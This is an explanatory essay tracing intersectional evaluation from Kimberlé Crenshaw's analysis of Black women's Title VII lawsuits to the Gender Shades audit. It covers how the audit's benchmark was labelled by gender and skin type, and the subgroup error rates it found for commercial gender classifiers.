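# Intersectional evaluation of machine learning systems, from Crenshaw to the Gender Shades audit

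## Crenshaw's legal argument and the basics of testing a classifier

An intersectional evaluation of a machine learning system reports how well the system works for combined groups, as well as for each attribute alone. A combined group is made up of people who share two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women; technical papers often call it an "intersectional subgroup". A simpler practice, single-axis evaluation, compares women with men and, separately, one racial group or skin type with another. Evaluators test combined groups because a system can look acceptable on each attribute alone and still fail people with a particular combination.

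Intersectional evaluation spread through machine learning after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades in 2018. Gender Shades audited three commercial programs that label a photographed face female or male. The worst program mislabelled about a third of darker-skinned women and hardly any lighter-skinned men. The idea behind the audit is about thirty years older and comes from American employment law. Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 for the view that systems such as racism and sexism work together, so nobody can understand their joint effect by studying each alone. Her evidence was a handful of lawsuits in which judges had to decide which people to count together, a decision that anyone who tests software for bias also has to make.

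### The General Motors lawsuit

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In June 1975 Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued under it. The defendants were General Motors, which had employed them at an assembly plant in St. Louis, and the plant's union, the United Automobile Workers. The women objected to the plant's "last hired, first fired" layoff rule, which mentions neither race nor sex. But under this rule, a plant that refused for years to hire Black women will lay them off first when business is bad, because it hired them last.

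The Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* gives the most exact account of the hiring. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Until May 1970 it kept women of every race off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without stopping production. The company blamed state laws that limited women's hours. It did employ women in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. It hired six Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By the end of 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off workers who had started after May 24, 1968, cutting the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept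 her job.

DeGraffenreid applied without success in 1968. She applied again in June 1973, started a week later, and was out of work by mid-January. She maintained that she would have applied in 1965 if the company had not discriminated, and a 1965 start date would have saved her job.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), District Judge Wangelin would not let the women sue as Black women. They could allege race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". He thought combining them would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. He also worried that it would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That worry is fair, and a very similar one arises in software testing, where every added attribute multiplies the number of groups.

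Judge Wangelin considered the sex and race claims separately. He rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act took effect, so in his view the seniority system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination. He also accepted the company's reliance on state law and dismissed as unsupported the plaintiffs' statements that its practices had deterred some of them from applying in the 1960s. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted it merged with another race case against General Motors. The plaintiffs objected that a merger would defeat the purpose of their suit. When the judge in the other case refused to take the claim, Wangelin dismissed the entire suit but left the plaintiffs free to bring the race claim again.

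The Eighth Circuit upheld part of this result and reversed part. It relied on other grounds, chiefly two Supreme Court decisions issued after the parties submitted the case, and said it did not entirely subscribe to the lower court's reasoning. The sentence that made the case famous, which rules out a "combination of both", is therefore the trial judge's position, and the appeals court declined to adopt it.

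### Who may represent whom

A court can also fail Black women by treating them as too unlike everyone else. Tommie Moore worked for Hughes Helicopters, a manufacturer in Culver City, California, and alleged that the company passed over Black women for supervisory posts and for the best-paid craft jobs, Labor Grades 15 to 20. Her main evidence was a count of employees by race and sex together, which Judge Choy (1983), in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc*, reproduced in his opinion. The figures for June 1979 were these:

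| Group | Labor Grades 15–20 | First-level supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 339 (77.9%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| White women | 6 (1.4%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| Black men | 35 (8.0%) | 10 (10.9%) |
| Black women | 0 (0.0%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| All employees, including other groups | 435 | 91 |

Black women made up 5.95% of the bargaining unit at the time, so their proportional share of the 435 top-grade jobs would have been about 26.

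Moore wanted to represent all women and all Black employees in the unit. The trial court allowed her to represent only Black women, and the appeals court agreed. Because she had complained to the federal employment commission as a Black woman and never simply as a woman, the judges doubted that she could represent white women. Her own testimony suggested that she did not think the company discriminated against Black men in choosing supervisors. Crenshaw's account omits this testimony, which makes the ruling on Black men look less arbitrary. The testimony does not justify the ruling on white women, and only eight of the 435 people in the top grades were women of any race.

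The restriction ruled out most of Moore's statistics, because she could no longer use the overall figures for women or for Black workers. Her claim was one of disparate impact, which requires a plaintiff to show with statistics that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) recounts that the court then narrowed the pool again, to Black women it considered qualified. For the upper-level jobs, the court pointed to figures for the Los Angeles area, where Black women held only 0.2% of comparable posts. At that rate, the expected number among 435 jobs is less than one, so a count of zero looks unremarkable. For the supervisors, the judges observed that two more promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected share, and they would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

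Courts sometimes barred Black women from representing Black men, even after the women had proved race discrimination. Travenol Laboratories made intravenous solutions at a plant in Cleveland, Mississippi, and had no Black employees until the Navy's affirmative action office pressed it in 1964 or 1965. Until 1968 it asked the state employment service to send men to work as material handlers and women to work as assemblers, a job that paid considerably less. Willie Mae Payne and two others sued in 1972 on behalf of all Black workers and applicants. The one man among the named plaintiffs withdrew for religious reasons, and the women added a charge of sex discrimination. In 1974 the trial court removed Black men from the class.

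In *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.*, Judge Williams (1982) explained why the appeals court upheld the trial court's refusal to let the Black women suing Travenol also represent Black men. The women claimed that Travenol favored men for the better jobs, and Black men were among those it favored, so their interests conflicted. He added that courts should look for an actual conflict before turning such a plaintiff away. Where an employer favors white men over everyone else, a Black woman may well be able to represent both women and Black workers. This rule is more careful than the one in *DeGraffenreid*, but its effect was still odd, because Black men got no share in the order meant to correct the race discrimination the trial court had found at the plant. A dissenting judge saw no reason to leave them out once the women's lawyers had proved discrimination against Black men too.

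### What Crenshaw concluded in 1989

Crenshaw acknowledges that her criticisms of the courts seem to conflict. She faults the court in *DeGraffenreid* for assuming that Black women's experience matches white women's, and the courts in *Moore* and *Payne* for finding it too different. She answers that these criticisms contradict each other only if discrimination against Black women must always take one form. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women or the same as Black men. Often they face both at once, which Crenshaw calls double discrimination. Sometimes they are discriminated against specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

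The General Motors record fits double discrimination fairly well. One practice kept women off most of the assembly line, and something else kept Black women, but not white women, out of the cushion room. Together, they left only one Black woman employed, as a janitor.

Crenshaw's best-known image is a road junction with traffic coming from four directions. A person standing in it can be hit by a car from any direction, or by several cars at once, and the skid marks do not always show which driver was responsible. A court that gives relief only after the plaintiff has proved discrimination based on either race or sex is like someone who will not call an ambulance until the driver has been identified.

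Crenshaw attributes the problem to the "single-axis framework," her term for thinking about disadvantage along one category at a time. In her account, the test in discrimination law is whether the plaintiff would have fared better "but for" her race, or "but for" her sex. This test works for a person with one disadvantage. A white woman can argue that she would have got the job but for her sex, and her race doesn't come up because it didn't harm her. As a result, white women's cases come to define sex discrimination, and the cases of better-placed Black people, often men, come to define race discrimination. Black women are protected to the extent that their experience resembles that of either group.

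In a footnote, Crenshaw points out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" are also a combined group. Under the logic of *DeGraffenreid*, they should lose, because they cannot prove race discrimination when white women do not suffer it, or sex discrimination when Black men do not. Yet Crenshaw knew of no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. Judges therefore cannot have resisted combined claims purely because of a technical concern about the statute.

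Crenshaw proposed rebuilding the existing analysis, starting from the people with the most disadvantages. She expected this to benefit people with a single disadvantage too. Including Black women in the analysis as it stood would not be enough, she wrote, because it was built around other people.

As Crenshaw acknowledged, not all courts took the approach in *DeGraffenreid*. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), another federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even where Black men and white women suffer none. In *Intersectionality and Title VII*, a history of the statute, Mayeri (2015) finds that by the mid-1990s most courts had stopped rejecting combined claims out of hand. Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues reported in 2011, however, that plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one characteristic were half as likely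 to win as other plaintiffs. In a 2009 study of a sample of cases that judges decided without a trial, Minna Kotkin found that employers won 96% of those with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases generally. Both findings are what one would expect if Crenshaw was right, but neither proves that judges are harsher on combined claims, since people with weak cases may add grounds in the hope that one will succeed.

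### Earlier Black feminist thought and the 1991 article

Crenshaw gave a name to something Black women had long argued. In April 1964, while the Senate was considering the civil rights bill, the lawyer Pauli Murray wrote a memorandum defending the clause that added sex to Title VII. According to Mayeri, Murray warned that without the clause the law would fail Black women, who can seldom tell whether an employer has turned them down for their race or their sex. Eleven years later, the plaintiffs in St. Louis faced a version of that problem.

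The Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group formed in Boston in 1974, saw oppression as a set of connected systems. The *Combahee River Collective Statement* (Smith, Smith and Frazier, 1977) described racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression as "interlocking". Members found it hard to separate race, class and sex oppression because they mostly experienced them at the same time. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins built on this idea, using "matrix of domination" for the overall arrangement of power in which such oppressions interlock. A white woman, for example, is advantaged by her race and disadvantaged by her sex. Collins was describing institutions more than lists of groups, and some scholars charge that computer science has adopted the group categories without her attention to institutions.

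Crenshaw's second article, *Mapping the Margins* (1991), moved from employment to violence against women of color and distinguished three kinds of intersectionality. Structural intersectionality concerns circumstances that combine to make a harm worse. For example, some immigrant women stayed with violent husbands because the law required two years of marriage before they could apply for permanent residence. Political intersectionality concerns movements whose agendas conflict. As an example, Crenshaw described asking the Los Angeles police for domestic violence figures by precinct, which would have given a rough picture by race because the city was segregated. The department declined, partly because campaigners against domestic violence feared that people would use the figures selectively to dismiss the whole issue as a minority problem. Representational intersectionality concerns how popular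 culture depicts women of color.

The article also makes clear that Crenshaw did not propose to abolish general categories such as "women" or "Black", which people organize around. She objected to how differences within those categories are treated. An evaluation that reports results both for combined groups and for each attribute alone is at least consistent with her position.

### An invented hiring table

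Arithmetic alone can produce the blind spot in *DeGraffenreid*. The numbers in this table are invented. A company receives 1,000 applications and hires 200 people.

| Invented group | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Black men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| **All men** | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| **All women** | 300 | 60 | 20% |
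| **All white applicants** | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| **All Black applicants** | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The company has never hired a Black woman, but a reader who sees only the bottom four rows will conclude that it treats the sexes alike and the races alike.

The overall rates are equal because the rate for a broad group is a weighted average of the rates for the groups inside it. Two thirds of the women who applied are white and one third are Black, so the rate for women is (2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 0%) = 20%. The high hiring rate for white women offsets the exclusion of Black women in the rate for women, and the high hiring rate for Black men offsets it in the rate for Black applicants.

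Perfect balance of this kind is rare, because another group has to be hired at an above-average rate to offset the zero. More commonly, the exclusion is hard to see because the combined group is small, and the smaller it is, the less its treatment affects any total. Suppose that only 10 of the 300 women are Black, that the company hires none of them, and that it hires white women at the same 20% rate as everyone else. The rate for women is then 58 out of 300, or 19.3%. Excluding every Black woman has lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, which most people would attribute to chance.

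The real plant's totals were not balanced, and the judge did not require them to be. It was enough for him that General Motors had hired some women.

### Testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and software that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. People test a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed collection of inputs paired with labels they believe are correct, and count how often the program's labels match. This doesn't require access to the program's code, so outsiders can test a commercial product by submitting inputs and studying the outputs. Such a test is called a black-box audit.

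The main figure reported is usually accuracy, the share of all inputs that the program labels correctly. Like the hiring totals, accuracy is a weighted average, so it can hide poor results for a small group. If a benchmark of 1,000 faces contains 20 darker-skinned women, a program that mislabels all 20 and gets everyone else right scores 98%.

Hence the group error rate, the share of a group's members whom the program labels wrongly. Take a gender classifier and an invented benchmark of 100 women and 100 men:

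| Invented test | Labelled female | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 80 | 20 |
| 100 men | 5 | 95 |

The error rate is 20% for women and 5% for men. The error gap, meaning the rate for the worst-served group minus the rate for the best-served, is 15 percentage points. Suppose that half of each sex is darker-skinned, and that 18 of the 20 mislabelled women and four of the five mislabelled men belong to the darker half. The error rate is then 18 out of 50, or 36%, for darker-skinned women and one out of 50, or 2%, for lighter-skinned men. The gap is now 34 points, although the program and the photographs are the same.

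Three more terms describe errors for a single label, in this case "female." Recall is the share of women whom the program labels female, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of faces labeled female that belong to women, here 80 out of 85, or about 94%. A false positive is a face that wrongly gets the label, here a man labeled female, and the false positive rate is the share of men labeled female, here 5%.

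Precision depends on the mix of people in the benchmark as well as on the program. If the same program is tested on 100 women and 900 men, it still finds 80 of the women and still mislabels 5% of the men, but 5% is now 45 people, so precision drops to 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Anyone comparing precision across groups therefore has to check that the mix is the same in each.

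Gender classification is unusual because the attribute that defines the group is also the label the program predicts. Every error on a woman labels her male, so the error rate for women is 100% minus recall for the label "female". A hiring tool can make two kinds of error, such as rejecting a qualified Black woman or passing an unqualified one, and a single error rate would combine them even though their consequences are very different.

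People often confuse gender classification with face recognition, partly because the same companies have sold both. Gender classification assigns a face to one of two categories without identifying the person. Face recognition decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, or searches a database for a match, as when police look for a suspect. Its errors also differ from those of gender classification. A false match links two different people and can lead police to the wrong person, while a false non-match fails to link two pictures of one person, who may then be unable to get into her own account. A high error rate for darker-skinned women in gender classification is a reason to test a company's face recognition on them too, but it does not replace that test, which requires several photographs of each person and a record of who is in each one. Testing gender classification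 requires only one photograph per person, but someone must first decide which gender and skin type to record for each face.

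## How the faces were chosen and labelled by gender and skin type

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own collection of faces to test gender classifiers, because few existing benchmarks recorded ethnicity and they knew of no gender classification benchmark that recorded skin type. The collection, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), holds the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. Each portrait is labelled by gender and skin type, and critics have disputed both labels.

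### Skin type in place of race

Crenshaw's plaintiffs sued as Black women. The worst-served group in Gender Shades is darker-skinned women, which is not the same group.

Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels partly because people who share one can look very different. Americans who identify as Black have a wide range of skin colors, so a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black celebrities would be a poor test of how a program handles darker-skinned Black people. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Buolamwini's (2017) master's thesis, which preceded the paper and is also titled *Gender Shades*, describes the case of Sandra Laing, whom South Africa's apartheid government classified as "coloured" because of her hair and skin, although her parents were white Afrikaners. Another reason to label skin directly is that default camera settings favor light skin, so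 dark skin is often badly exposed, which can cause a program to make errors whatever the person's ancestry.

Skin type is a sensible label for testing software that works from pixels, but the result is then about skin type rather than race, which in Crenshaw's cases is a social position. PPB counts a light-skinned Black woman as lighter-skinned and a dark-skinned woman of Indian descent as darker-skinned.

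People who retell the result often lose this distinction. Even the project's own web page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, says the worst result was a failure on more than one in three "women of color". PPB can't support that broad a claim. All but about eight of its darker-skinned women sat in the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and nobody in it held office in Asia or the Americas. "Black women" is closer, since most of these women are probably Black Africans, but that is a guess based on where they held office. Buolamwini was more careful in her thesis. She thought failure on darker skin could serve as a rough proxy for failure on people whom Americans would not consider White, but she warned against assuming that a program will do equally badly on darker-skinned women from different populations.

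### What the older benchmarks contained

Before building PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru checked two existing benchmarks. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2015, contained images of 500 public figures, and its makers had aimed for geographic variety. Adience, from 2014, tests gender and age classification on photographs from Flickr. It includes 2,284 people, 2,194 of whom had pictures clear enough to label. One author assigned a skin type to one picture of each person. She classed 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those labelled in Adience as lighter-skinned.

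| Group | IJB-A | Adience | PPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 22 (4.4%) | 162 (7.4%) | about 271 (21.3%) |
| Darker-skinned men | 80 (16.0%) | 140 (6.4%) | about 318 (25.0%) |
| Lighter-skinned women | 101 (20.2%) | 979 (44.6%) | about 296 (23.3%) |
| Lighter-skinned men | 297 (59.4%) | 913 (41.6%) | about 385 (30.3%) |
| All | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |

The PPB counts are approximate because the paper gives only percentages for the four groups. The paper also contains two errors about Adience. A figure caption gives the share of darker-skinned women as 4.4%, which is the share for IJB-A. The text also describes lighter-skinned men as the largest group in all three benchmarks, although Adience has more lighter-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

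The thesis suggests how each benchmark became so lopsided. IJB-A consists of famous people, and fame is unevenly distributed. In January 2017, for example, women led 11 of the world's 193 governments. Adience was balanced by gender, but its faces are those of people who posted on Flickr and their friends and families. Its makers also used face-detection software to gather the pictures. If that software misses darker faces, they never enter the benchmark, so testing on it can't reveal the problem.

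Neither collection would have been very useful for the audit. IJB-A includes only 22 darker-skinned women, so a single mistake would change the error rate for that group by 4.5 percentage points.

### Six parliaments

Members of parliament are convenient test subjects because their names and titles are public and governments post their portraits online, often under permissive licences. Buolamwini picked the countries from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking of parliaments by their share of women. Rwanda came first, with 61%. Iceland, Sweden and Finland also ranked high and have mostly light-skinned populations. She added Senegal and South Africa, the next African countries on the list, to balance them.

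| Country | People in PPB | Women | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |

The portraits are easy for a face program to analyze because people pose in a similar way, in steady light, and either smile or look neutral. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an optimistic sample and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. PPB has no children, since parliaments set a minimum age. It also has only one picture of each person, so it cannot be used to test face recognition.

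For the thesis, one research assistant labelled everyone, using guidance from a skin cancer website and without formal training in skin typing. For the paper, three annotators, including both authors, recorded a gender and a skin type for each person, and Helen Raynham, a surgical dermatologist, made the final decision on skin type. The totals barely changed, from 281 to about 271 darker-skinned women and from 315 to about 318 darker-skinned men. Changes to individual labels may have cancelled out, but the dermatologist clearly did not overturn the original labels as a whole.

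Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six Fitzpatrick types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). They knew that anyone judging skin type from a photograph could easily be off by one type. After the merger, such an error changes a face's group only when it confuses types III and IV.

### Judging skin type from a photograph

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating white patients with skin disorders. It sorted people into four types by how their skin reacts to the sun, and he added types V and VI for darker skin only in 1988. As a result, Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, three of the six types can apply to people whom others see as White, leaving three for everyone else. In the thesis's labelling, 310 of the 596 darker-skinned people are type VI, so the scale hides any differences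 among them. That is a real loss, but because it hides differences within a group, it can't have created the gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

Relying on photographs is a bigger problem. Doctors establish a Fitzpatrick type by asking patients how they burn and tan, or by examining them in person, and nobody did either for PPB. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, criticized Gender Shades and several later studies for this. They worked with a Maryland test facility affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security, which had photographed 345 volunteers on nine devices and measured their skin with a colormeter, a hand-held instrument that lights a small patch of skin and records its color. Software estimates of skin lightness from the photographs varied a good deal between pictures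 of the same person, and only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation.

The volunteers also answered the standard Fitzpatrick questionnaire. Their answers matched their self-reported race better than they matched the measured lightness of their skin, even though auditors had adopted Fitzpatrick type to get away from race. Howard and colleagues concluded that evaluators should not use Fitzpatrick type as a measure of skin tone.

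Human judges can allow for bad lighting, which simple software can't, but they have their own biases. Several of the same researchers tested this in a later study, *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024). About 1,500 volunteers used pictures from three cameras to rate the skin tone of eight Black and White people whose skin the laboratory had measured. The volunteers seemed to correct for some of the differences between cameras, but their ratings also showed biases related to race. Seeing the whole face may contribute to these biases. *Skin Deep* (2023), a study of skin tone annotation, points out that a face gives annotators useful context but also cues about race and ethnicity.

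Gender Shades divides lighter from darker people between Fitzpatrick types III and IV, where judgement is particularly unreliable. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) asked three non-experts to label faces on the Fitzpatrick scale. The labellers so rarely agreed on who was type III and who was type IV that the researchers merged the two types.

Confusion between types III and IV affects PPB less than most collections, because the skin types in its countries are mostly near opposite ends of the scale. In the thesis's labelling, only 217 of PPB's 1,270 people (17%) are type III or IV, compared with 283 of 500 (57%) in IJB-A. Doubtful labels therefore weaken the claims about the older benchmarks more than they weaken the audit. If one in five of IJB-A's type III people really belonged in type IV, the benchmark would be 29% darker-skinned instead of 20%, which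 is still skewed, but less so.

Random mistakes by the annotators mix lighter and darker people together, which tends to make a gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Mistakes that depend on the quality of the photograph are worse, because a dim portrait may both make a person look darker to the annotator and cause the program to err. The audit then attributes to skin type an error that came partly from the lighting. In a simulation by Howard and colleagues, only skin lightness affected a program's performance, yet noisy estimates of lightness could make race look like the cause.

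### Country and skin type nearly coincide

About 97% of PPB's darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and about 87% of its lighter-skinned people sat in Nordic ones. The European portraits tend to have higher resolution, while those from Rwanda and Senegal vary more in pose and lighting. Hairstyles and dress presumably differ too. A gap in accuracy between lighter and darker people in PPB could come from any of these differences.

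South Africa is the only country with substantial numbers of both darker-skinned members (346) and lighter-skinned members (91), and its portraits are the most consistent in the collection. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated their analysis on South Africans alone and found a similar pattern, which is good evidence that differences in picture quality do not explain the results. The evidence is weaker for women, because only about 27 of the lighter-skinned South Africans are female. The analysis also does not separate the effect of skin type from the effects of facial shape or hair, which also vary among South Africans.

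### Two genders, assigned by other people

The annotators worked out each member's gender from their name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph. They used "female" and "male" to mean people whom others perceive as women or men. All the audited products used only those two labels, and the companies did not document whether they referred to sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender reductionist but adopted it because they could score the products only against labels of the same kind. The labels are probably almost all correct for legislators with published names and titles, but PPB cannot be used to measure how the products treat transgender people, or people who are neither women nor men.

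Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested this with labels people had chosen for themselves. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, keeping only clear pictures of a single face, and ran them through gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the four programs correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs tagged #woman, 97.6% of those tagged #man, 87.3% of those tagged #transwoman and 70.5% of those tagged #transman. Amazon's program correctly classified only 61.7% of the #transman photographs. For the remaining hashtags, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, Scheuerman and colleagues set accuracy at 0% without counting, because the programs could output only "male" or "female", neither of which would be correct.

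Hashtags are imperfect labels. Some people who post under #man are trans men, and those who tag their pictures #transman are not a random sample of trans men. The researchers destroyed the image files to protect the people in the photographs, so nobody can repeat the test on the same pictures. They also scored the programs by hashtag alone, so the results don't show how the programs perform on darker-skinned trans women. Still, the 27-point difference between men and trans men is too large for a few ambiguous tags to explain.

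Scheuerman and colleagues argue that more varied training pictures would not remove the bias, because it starts with the designers' decision to offer two categories. That is plainly right for non-binary people. It is less obvious for trans men and women, whose genders the two categories include, and the researchers themselves suspect that the training data contained few or no trans people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) takes the argument about categories further by treating gender as a matter of self-identification, and faults earlier technical fixes for neglecting the relationship between the program and the person it classifies.

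### Newer scales and datasets

The best-known alternative to Fitzpatrick is the Monk Skin Tone scale, a palette of ten shades by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, tested whether people can use the scale reliably. They photographed 19 people in varied poses and lighting and had five annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana label each image. The median label came within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people.

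That is encouraging, but a one-step error can put a face in the wrong group if someone later splits the scale in two, and the standard of comparison was Monk's judgement, not an instrument. Ratings also varied by the annotator's location. In a smaller trial, professional photographers in India mostly put one person at steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States put the same person at steps 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. PPB had too few annotators by that standard, even with a dermatologist involved.

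Lafargue and colleagues kept the Fitzpatrick types for their audits rather than use the ten-shade Monk scale, because doctors have defined the types thoroughly and because ten shades make it harder to separate groups and detect bias. Cook and colleagues object that outsiders don't know how Monk arrived at the ten colors. They built a rival scale from 2,517 colormeter readings, with shades at even steps of lightness, and volunteers matched their own skin more accurately on it. Lightness alone may not be enough to describe skin color. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, notes in its survey of the field that Fitzpatrick types also miss differences in hue. The survey adds that direct color measurement is more stable, though makeup and redness can still distort it.

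Another change is to ask people about themselves. Casual Conversations, a Facebook dataset of videos of paid participants, has self-reported age and gender, though annotators still labelled skin tone. Schumann and colleagues point out that self-reported labels show how a system works for people with a given identity, while annotators' labels show how it works for people who look a certain way. An auditor could reasonably want both, even for a classifier that relies only on appearance.

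Sony AI has gone furthest in this direction. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset, FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. Sony asked for pronouns rather than gender because pronouns are less private and carry less risk of misgendering someone. Participants agreed to the use of their pictures for testing AI, and they can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. PPB, by contrast, relied on the terms of use of government websites, and IBM's Diversity in Faces used Flickr pictures without asking the people in them. Of the 27 earlier datasets that the paper compares with FHIBE, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their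 makers.

Sony's FHIBE dataset was expensive to build. Data vendors charged nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, about a third of which made it into the first release, and checking, legal work and the data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The images are also less varied than those from the open web, and programs often do better on them. Sony did not replace the Fitzpatrick scale, so darker skin is still classified coarsely. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone splits FHIBE into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

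FHIBE does let researchers check whether skin type can stand in for ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found much larger differences in performance between groups defined by both skin type and ancestry than between groups defined by either one alone. Some of this is to be expected, since the best and worst results usually lie further apart among many small groups than among a few large ones. A clearer example is RetinaFace, a program that finds faces in pictures, which did worst on people of African ancestry with type II skin who use he/him pronouns. Gender Shades would have counted them as lighter-skinned men. Another face finder, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use she/her pronouns.

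## What the Gender Shades audit measured and found

Buolamwini gave a TED talk about face detection software that could not find her face until she put on a white mask. She then ran her profile photo through four online demonstrations of facial analysis software, according to the project's website. Two found no face and the other two labelled her male. She began the audit to learn whether the problem was specific to her features or whether a larger set of faces, the 1,270 portraits in PPB, would give similar results.

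### Three commercial products

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through Microsoft's Cognitive Services Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition API and the API of Face++, a computer vision company based in China. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's software send in a picture and get an answer back, so the typical customers were people building other products.

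Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM because both had invested heavily in AI, held large shares of the market for machine learning services and offered public demonstrations. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. They added Face++ because earlier evidence showed that face recognition systems from Western countries do better on Western faces and systems from Asian countries do better on Asian ones, and they wanted to see whether gender classifiers follow the same pattern. PPB has no Asian parliament, so they could test only the Western half of the pattern. Face++ had the lowest accuracy of the three on the Nordic portraits, 94.9% in Buolamwini's thesis against 97.2% for IBM and 99.0% for Microsoft, which is weak evidence for the pattern.

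In 2017, none of the three companies reported its accuracy on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation, and none said what pictures it had trained on. Microsoft warned that its results "may not always be 100% precise", and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

Buolamwini tested the products with their default settings, reasoning that a developer in a hurry might not change them. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, "female" or "male", while IBM also returned a confidence score. The results describe the products as they were in spring 2017. IBM said it was already replacing the version she tested, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller accuracy gaps by August 2018.

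### From one accuracy figure to four groups

Overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. The table shows these results as error rates, first for everyone, then by one attribute at a time, then for the four combined groups. The headcounts come from the paper's percentages and are approximate for the groups that involve gender.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
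|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% (probably about 10%) | 7.1% |
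| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The gaps of 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points between the rows for women and men already make it hard for a company to quote the first row and defend a claim that its product works on everybody in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found gaps of this kind in 2015, when it tested nine gender classifiers and found them 1.8 to 12.5 points less accurate on women. It looked at ethnicity only through country of origin, and none of its ten countries was in Africa or the Caribbean. The gaps of 11.8 to 19.2 points between darker and lighter people in PPB were the newer finding.

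Single-axis results still give the wrong idea of who bears the errors. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women averages 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, so the combined figure makes the problem look moderate and common to all women. About 56 of the roughly 61 women Microsoft mislabelled were darker-skinned. Lighter-skinned women were mislabelled less often than men overall.

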